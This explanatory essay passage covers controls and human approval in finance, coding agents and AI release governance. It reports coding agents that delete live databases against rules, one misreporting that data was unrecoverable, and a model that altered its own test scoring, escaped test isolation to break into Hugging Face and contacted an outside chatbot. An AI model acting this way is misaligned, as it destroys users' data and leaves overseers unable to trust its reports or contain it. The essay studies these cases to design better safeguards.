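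Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one. The easiest way to record this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were paying it off, and send the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it would stay in the bank. Flexcube sent money out by default. Citibank's manual explained that, to prevent this, an employee had to tick three boxes, labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, and enter the wash account's number beside each.

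1. A contractor in India ticked only PRINCIPAL.
2. His team manager checked the entry and thought it was right.
3. A senior Citibank manager in Delaware approved it, writing, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

Flexcube then displayed a warning to the team manager: "Funds will be sent out of the bank". The warning did not include an amount, and he expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "yes".

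All three men considered where the principal would go, and any of them could have stopped the payment, so the approval was not a formality. But they all wrongly believed that one box was enough.

Suppose each of three checkers misses 10 percent of errors. If they err independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the errors, or one in 1,000. But if they share the same misunderstanding, the second and third catch nothing that the first missed.

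| Why the checkers miss errors | Errors that pass three checkers | Errors that pass four |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half independent, half a shared misunderstanding | About 1 in 20 | About 1 in 20 |
| Entirely a shared misunderstanding | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

In the middle row, everyone misses the 5 percent of errors that involve the shared misunderstanding, however many checkers there are. Another checker with the same training would catch almost no more errors, so a different kind of check would be much more useful. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money for the interest. Software that compared the money coming in with the money about to go out would have found a gap of $894 million, regardless of what anyone believed about the boxes. Citibank made this kind of comparison only at about nine the next morning, and the team manager quickly found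 the discrepancy.

Citibank asked for the money back that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned $385 million, but ten others refused to return about $500 million. Revlon was deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 percent of face value, so lenders who returned the money might never be repaid in full.

Under New York law, people who receive money by mistake normally have to return it. An exception lets creditors keep a mistaken payment of what a debtor owes them if they had no notice of the mistake. In 2021 the trial judge, Jesse Furman, applied this exception, partly because the payments matched what the lenders were owed to the penny. The Second Circuit set aside his judgment in September 2022. It held that the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. None of the managers who refused to return the money had contacted Citibank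 or Revlon to ask about the payment.

Citibank spent two years in court over a payment that took about an hour to prepare and approve, but a much larger error in April 2024 was far easier to fix. CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* cites a Financial Times report that Citigroup credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the mistake, and a third noticed it 90 minutes after the bank processed the payment. The money had not left the bank, so Citigroup could reverse the credit a few hours later.

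### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a technician had failed to update one of eight servers. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

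Knight's order router, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a feature Knight had abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted them and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

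When technicians installed the new code in late July, one of them missed the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check. Before the market opened on 1 August, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

At 9:30 the eighth server began sending orders without counting how many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff tried to fix the problem while SMARS was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. After 45 minutes Knight had unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold.

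The Knight account where these positions accumulated had a spending limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At the average rate that morning, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The main monitoring screen did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It requires brokers to block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, with limited exceptions. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the broker must be able to monitor the checks directly, and that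 nobody else may adjust them during trading. A broker may use another company's software, but the developer must be independent of the customer whose trades the software limits. This independence matters because a customer in a hurry has a reason to loosen the limits.

Brokers can rely on human checks for trades that people handle entirely by hand, but they need automated controls if any electronic system helps carry out the trade.

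Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The SEC brought the case against the company rather than the technician, which was fair because a simple second check could have caught his mistake. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices. It corrected that system but did not consider whether others could also send mistaken orders.

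### Coding agents with access to live data

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands as well as write code. If it has a password to a company's live systems, it can act on a bad guess without anyone else taking part.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent made by Replit. During a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, the agent deleted the application's live database. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, it then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its restore system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

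The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change live data. Replit's new separation removes that permission during development.

A similar incident in late April 2026 involved PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Its agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a password did not match. It looked for another way in and found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the company's live database and backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the most recent backup he could recover was three months old.

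Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent had a written rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Strictly, the rule concerned Git, a tool for managing versions of code, but the agent wrote afterwards that deleting a database was far worse than the examples in the rule. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* quotes Crane's conclusion that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Similarly, Citibank's manual was correct, but the Flexcube software did not enforce it.

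Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* attributes the loss to missing controls, some of which Railway has since added.

| Control | Before the deletion | What Railway changed |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A token created for managing web addresses could delete live data | It is making permissions easier to restrict, and offers short-lived tokens |
| Time to undo | 48 hours for deletions made on Railway's website, none for those made by a program | 48 hours for both |
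| Separate backups | Deleting a volume deleted its backups too | It delays deleting the backups |
| Approval by a person | None for this command | Railway's own agent prepares destructive changes for review |

The first row and the last two rows of Railway's changes come from a summary of the company's blog post. Tom's Hardware quotes the post itself on the new 48-hour period and reports that Railway recovered PocketOS's data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

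Railway's chief executive told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but the company's technical documentation described these deletions as permanent. Another customer had lost a volume in the same way on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee told the customer that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on the website.

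PocketOS was also at fault, because its agent could read a powerful token and the company had no recent backup elsewhere. News reports emphasized the agent's "confession", a message listing the rules it had broken. The message may help investigators, but PocketOS is still accountable to the rental businesses that could not see their bookings.

Crane complained that Railway had not asked anyone to type "DELETE" before erasing the volume. Such a prompt would help a careless person, but an agent can type "DELETE" too. The approval request should go to someone whose password the agent cannot use, and it should list exactly what will be deleted. The approver also needs a different source of information from the agent's. A second copy of the same model, given the same instructions, might make the same mistake as the first, much as Citibank's checkers did.

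### Proposals for recording a bank's permission

Banks that let AI propose payments also have a timing problem. Suppose software approves a payment at noon, the bank withdraws the software's permission at 12:05, and the payment goes out at 12:10 based on the earlier approval. Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, propose that the bank check everything again when it commits to the payment. In one indivisible step, its system would:

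- confirm that the permission is still valid
- check that total payments stay below a shared limit
- check that insurance or other funds could cover the possible losses
- reserve the money and save a record of the decision.

Checking and recording each payment in one indivisible step prevents simultaneous payments from jointly exceeding a limit. If the limit is 70 and two payments of 40 arrive together, each fits on its own, but they add up to 80. A system that checks both before recording either may approve both.

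The record would also include the rule the bank authorised and the rule the software applied. Suppose the bank authorises its software to choose the check that is quickest for the customer, but a configuration error makes it choose the one that takes staff the least effort. The software would run as configured, and an ordinary log of amounts and times would not show that the configuration was wrong.

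Kurz and colleagues tested parts of this in simulations with invented payments.

| Part of the proposal | Result in simulation | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Checking permission again | Of 123 cases that should have been blocked, a system relying on old information released 23, and one that checked again released none | Whether a real bank's systems would learn of a withdrawal in time |
| Enforcing shared limits | Checking current information gave the right approvals in all 624 sequences of events | Speed with a real bank's volume of payments |
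| Keeping records | All five chosen facts were recoverable from each of 47 complete records | Whether reviewers could use the records to work out what went wrong |
| Letting staff stop a payment | The software correctly applied a time limit for stopping it | Whether busy staff could act within that time |

These results show that the rules work as designed under the researchers' assumptions, but not that an AI system would propose sensible payments, because the simulations did not include a language model making decisions. The two programs that passed every test shared some code and followed the same specification, so their agreement cannot reveal a mistake in that specification, as Kurz and colleagues acknowledge. A survey with 15 responses helped refine the proposal, but it measured opinions about an imagined case.

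Other designs cover parts of the same problem. Kurz and colleagues describe Google's Agentic Payment Protocol, which specifies how to record a customer's authority for a purchase and keep evidence for disputes. Another proposal, Mandato, combines digitally signed permissions with quotas, referral to a person and linked records. A signed permission can prove what someone authorised, but not that they understood it, so the three people who handled the Revlon payment could have signed their approvals digitally and still sent the $894 million.

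Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting the weight given to an AI's recommendations as evidence about its reliability accumulates. If the AI recommends putting 80 percent of a fund in shares, the usual method recommends 50 percent, and the AI's weight is a quarter, the fund puts in 57.5 percent. Dixon tested the method on artificial data and past market prices, not in a working company. It did best in most simulated conditions, but a simpler method did better when the AI was consistently poor. Averaging suits investments because a manager can adjust them by degrees, but it does not help decide whether an agent may delete a database, which must be either allowed or refused.

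### What should run without approval

Suppose a coding agent makes 200 changes a day and a person needs three minutes to review each. Reviewing them all would take ten hours, so the company would need more than one reviewer or have to let changes wait. If only four of the changes cannot be undone, reviewing those takes 12 minutes. A company can therefore keep most of the agent's speed by letting it make reversible changes automatically and requiring approval for the rest.

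A 48-hour recovery period lets a company reverse an agent's mistake only if someone notices it within 48 hours. PocketOS noticed its missing database quickly, but a slight change to rental prices might go unnoticed for weeks. The agent must also be unable to delete the backups or shorten the recovery period. Restoring a file does not undo everything that happened in the meantime, such as a leak of customers' data.

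Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server erased a finished season. Tested backups on a system the agent cannot reach would make such a deletion reversible, and may cost less than having someone approve every command. A company without such backups should not give an agent permission to delete its only copy.

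For trading, however, the only practical control is an automated limit on the total. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to approve individually, and each was small enough to look harmless. A completed trade is also hard to undo. A limit that is too low will sometimes block legitimate orders.

Installing the router's software was a much better place for human approval, because it happened rarely and affected every later trade. Suppose only one installation in a million would cause a $460 million loss, and a second technician would catch half of those mistakes. The check would still be worth $230 per installation, probably more than the cost of the few minutes needed to compare eight servers. A company could relax the check as evidence accumulates, as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals, but a few hundred successful installations would be far too few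 to show that such a rare disaster will not happen.

In an emergency, one person should be able to stop a malfunctioning trading system immediately, but restarting it should require two people. Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect such a system from the market, and they spent part of the 45 minutes making the problem worse. An unnecessary stop would leave some customers' orders unfilled, but each extra minute of trading cost Knight about $10 million.

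## Company boards and the release of AI models

Company directors approve mergers, budgets and large risks, usually on the advice of managers, lawyers and bankers, and other people carry out what they approve. AI can now write some of that advice. At companies that develop AI, leaders must also decide whether a new model is safe enough to release.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the state's *General Corporation Law*, a board manages the company or directs the people who do. Every director must be a "natural person", so a program cannot hold a seat.

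Directors must inform themselves before they decide. If they do so, act in good faith and have no personal stake, courts generally defer to their decision even if it turns out badly. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls this the business judgment rule.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees, so they do not have to check everything themselves. They may also rely on an outside expert if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence. *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes good faith as the most important of these conditions and the hardest to define.

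The best-known case on uninformed directors is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, had negotiated its sale to the investor Jay Pritzker at $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. He called a board meeting on a Saturday in September 1980 without telling the outside directors why, and presented the deal in 20 minutes. The directors had no written summary, and the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study it. They approved the sale after about two hours.

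The Delaware Supreme Court held by three votes to two that the directors had been grossly negligent. They said they had relied on Van Gorkom and on the finance chief, Donald Romans, who had told them that $55 was at the low end of a fair range. The court accepted that an oral report can qualify for protection, but not if directors rely on it blindly. By asking a few questions, these directors would have learned that Van Gorkom had not read the agreement and that Romans had studied whether a buyer could finance the purchase with borrowed money, not what the company was worth.

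The dissenters had a reasonable point, since the directors were experienced, knew the company well and got a price far above the market price. The case settled for $23.5 million. In 1986 Delaware let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for bad faith or disloyalty, and most large companies have done so. *Van Gorkom* remains a good guide to how a board should use advice, but the exemption means that directors who ignore the ruling rarely pay damages.

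### Relying on an AI's analysis

Section 141(e) does not mention software. It protects directors only when they rely on the company's records or on information presented by people or board committees. A board that simply asked a chatbot whether to sell the company would have a weak claim to protection. The board would be safer if an officer or outside expert checked the analysis and presented it as their own advice.

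| What went wrong at Trans Union | What a board using an AI analysis should do |
|---|---|
| Romans had studied a different question | Read the instructions given to the AI, and check that they match the decision |
| Van Gorkom had not read the agreement | Ask the presenter what they checked against the original documents |
| Van Gorkom had suggested the price himself | Find out which assumptions came from managers who want the deal |
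| The directors had no time to read | Get the analysis and its assumptions several days before the vote |

The company should also test the system on past deals with known outcomes. This would help show that the company chose the system with reasonable care.

An accurate analysis can mislead a board if its caveats are lost before it reaches the directors. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this "qualification attrition". Suppose an AI values a company at $600 million if its largest customer renews a contract and $300 million if not, and estimates a two-thirds chance of renewal. The weighted average is $500 million. A manager's summary gives only that figure, and the board pays $450 million. The arithmetic is correct, but directors who knew about the contract could have made part of the price depend on its renewal.

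Hill's argument is theoretical, and summaries lost caveats long before AI. But AI makes it easy to produce a polished summary of a summary, so more caveats may disappear before the directors see anything.

### A program with a vote in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, holds the state's stakes in many of the country's largest companies. In October 2025 it presented an AI system called SKAI as a voting member of its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" that analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, according to Marabai's *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025).

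SKAI took part in its first meeting that month, chaired by Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov. The agenda covered the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The fund does not appear to have published how SKAI voted at that meeting or since. The fund's management has since used the name for a broader, company-wide AI system with a platform for real-time data, described in Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*.

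The legal basis for SKAI's vote is unclear. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, like Delaware's corporate law, reserves board seats for natural persons, though a separate statute also governs Samruk-Kazyna. The state, as sole shareholder, elects the human directors, of whom there were seven in April 2025, according to KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). If SKAI's vote counts as an eighth and a motion needs a majority of all eight, four human directors can no longer pass a motion against the other three unless SKAI votes with them or the chair has a casting vote.

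Fergana, a Central Asian news agency, asked whether SKAI was a publicity stunt. SKAI is an adviser, despite its title, unless its vote has legal force, in which case nobody on the board is clearly accountable for that vote. The staff who choose SKAI's documents and instructions can influence how it votes, but the shareholder did not elect them as directors.

SKAI is also a poor substitute for an independent director, whose job includes challenging the managers, because those managers are developing the system and could presumably change it. If the fund instead sent SKAI's advice to the directors before each meeting and recorded their reasons whenever they rejected it, the fund would get the same analysis and human directors would answer for every vote.

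### Who decides whether to release a model

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the final decision with people. Their safety policies divide the work as follows.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report |
| Recommend | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders | The experts, with criticism from other staff |
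| Decide | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Object | The advisory group can ask for more tests or protections | Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an outside review |
| Oversee | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Trust |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership reject the advisory group's recommendations. The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

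When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the company's oversight committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed it. It is less clear who assesses the risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

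Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, helps make decisions under it and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The board must approve those changes after consulting the Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. The board and the Trust normally learn of a Risk Report after the officer and the chief executive have approved it. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

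### Two models with different routes to release

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview, with a section on how it makes release decisions. Because of a large increase in the model's capabilities, Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public, and gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make these decisions. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the internal criticism they received, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone advised a different course.

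Anthropic said it would use the findings to design safeguards for later models. By September it was releasing the same model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain risky work in biology and cybersecurity.

Developers also judge new models by comparing them with older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). The comparison saves work, but any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the new one. Small increases in risk can also add up. If a model is followed by five others, each 10 percent riskier than the one before, the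 last is 61 percent riskier than the original.

OpenAI's Astra shows how a rating can change a model's development before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's cyberattack capabilities. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to be rated Critical and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI has since released Astra models, so the rating set conditions for release but did not prevent it.

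### When a model helps to test itself

Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a model with bad aims could use such work to influence the measurements.

This can go wrong even if the model has no bad aims. Suppose a test has 200 dangerous tasks, and the company will add safeguards if the model can do 40 percent of them. The model completes 60, or 30 percent. But earlier, while fixing a bug, it changed the scoring software to count tasks that run out of time as failures, and 30 tasks end that way. If it could have finished all 30 with more time, its true score is 45 percent. The executives would see only the 30 percent and have no reason to ask about the time limit.

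Letting a model work on the software that checks it weakens the separation of duties, much as letting a clerk maintain the software that checks their own payments would. But a company that banned this would lose a useful tool, because AI can write tests quickly and find bugs that people miss.

In February, Anthropic responded by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) explained that the model did not reach the company's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Its current policy goes further and recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers consider whether AI has manipulated much of the key safety evidence. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems. The model doing the search should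 not be the one under test, or a closely related model that might miss the same problems.

As a simple additional check, staff could keep a copy of the testing software that the model has never been able to change, and use it to rerun a random sample of tests. They could also run the tests on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. If the tests don't detect the misbehavior, a good result for the new model is weak evidence that it behaves well.

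A model may interfere with a test by escaping from it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI research model got around the controls isolating it during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Agents that were supposed to be separate also exchanged messages through a shared file service. According to the article, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, monitors all their research use and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order.

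Someone still has to order a training run to stop. In September, an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run, and a faster shutdown mechanism would have saved little of that time. Staff need the authority to stop a run as soon as they see a suspicious alert, before they understand the cause.

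### The company that decides also profits

Unlike a drug company during a trial, an AI developer sees every test result as it arrives. It also employs most of the assessors and earns money from the release.

Even honest executives may take too much risk, because they and their shareholders bear only part of the harm. Suppose that releasing a model a month early earns a company $1 billion but has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion. If the company is worth $50 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. The company therefore gains on average from releasing early, but everyone else is worse off on average unless the model's users benefit a great deal from having it a month sooner.

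Voluntary policies constrain this incentive only as long as the company keeps them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy turned its more ambitious protections into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy ultimately depends on trust because the company can change it at any time.

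Anthropic replies that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but every competitor can make it too, and if all of them act on it, nobody pauses. Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong protections. That promise does not cover the hardest case, a close race against a careless competitor.

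Developers sometimes give up revenue for safety. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. But California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has not yet tested those claims.

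### Outside evaluators and a power to block

OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would give four organisations deep access to its internal systems. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. OpenAI has promised public reports, so outsiders would not have to rely only on the company's own account.

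These evaluators can embarrass OpenAI, but the announcement gives them no power to stop a release. OpenAI also chose them, and an evaluator that wants further access has a reason to be tactful. Anthropic's rules on independence are stricter in some respects. Its outside reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. But they receive the Risk Report around the time the board does, after the executives have approved it, and have 30 days to comment, so their review may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic says it wants the review to happen earlier.

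Two recent proposals would go beyond voluntary review. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people have time to test it first.

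Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on capability. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because the scores come from its internal code.

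The US government may already be able to stop a release under other laws. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party archive page, reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 after an export-control directive. Anthropic's July system card lists Fable 5 as generally available, so the suspension seems to have been short.

If the government could block a release permanently, it could keep useful models from the public, including models that find security flaws before attackers do, and officials could punish a company they dislike. A temporary hold would limit both risks, especially if the government had to publish its reasons and a court could lift the hold. In the earlier example, a month's delay costs the company $1 billion and the expected damage is $2 billion, so the hold is worthwhile only if testers would catch and fix at least half of such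 dangers in that month. Testers are more likely to do so if they already work inside the company when the hold begins. An independent body should assign them and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no company can replace a tester who recommends a delay.
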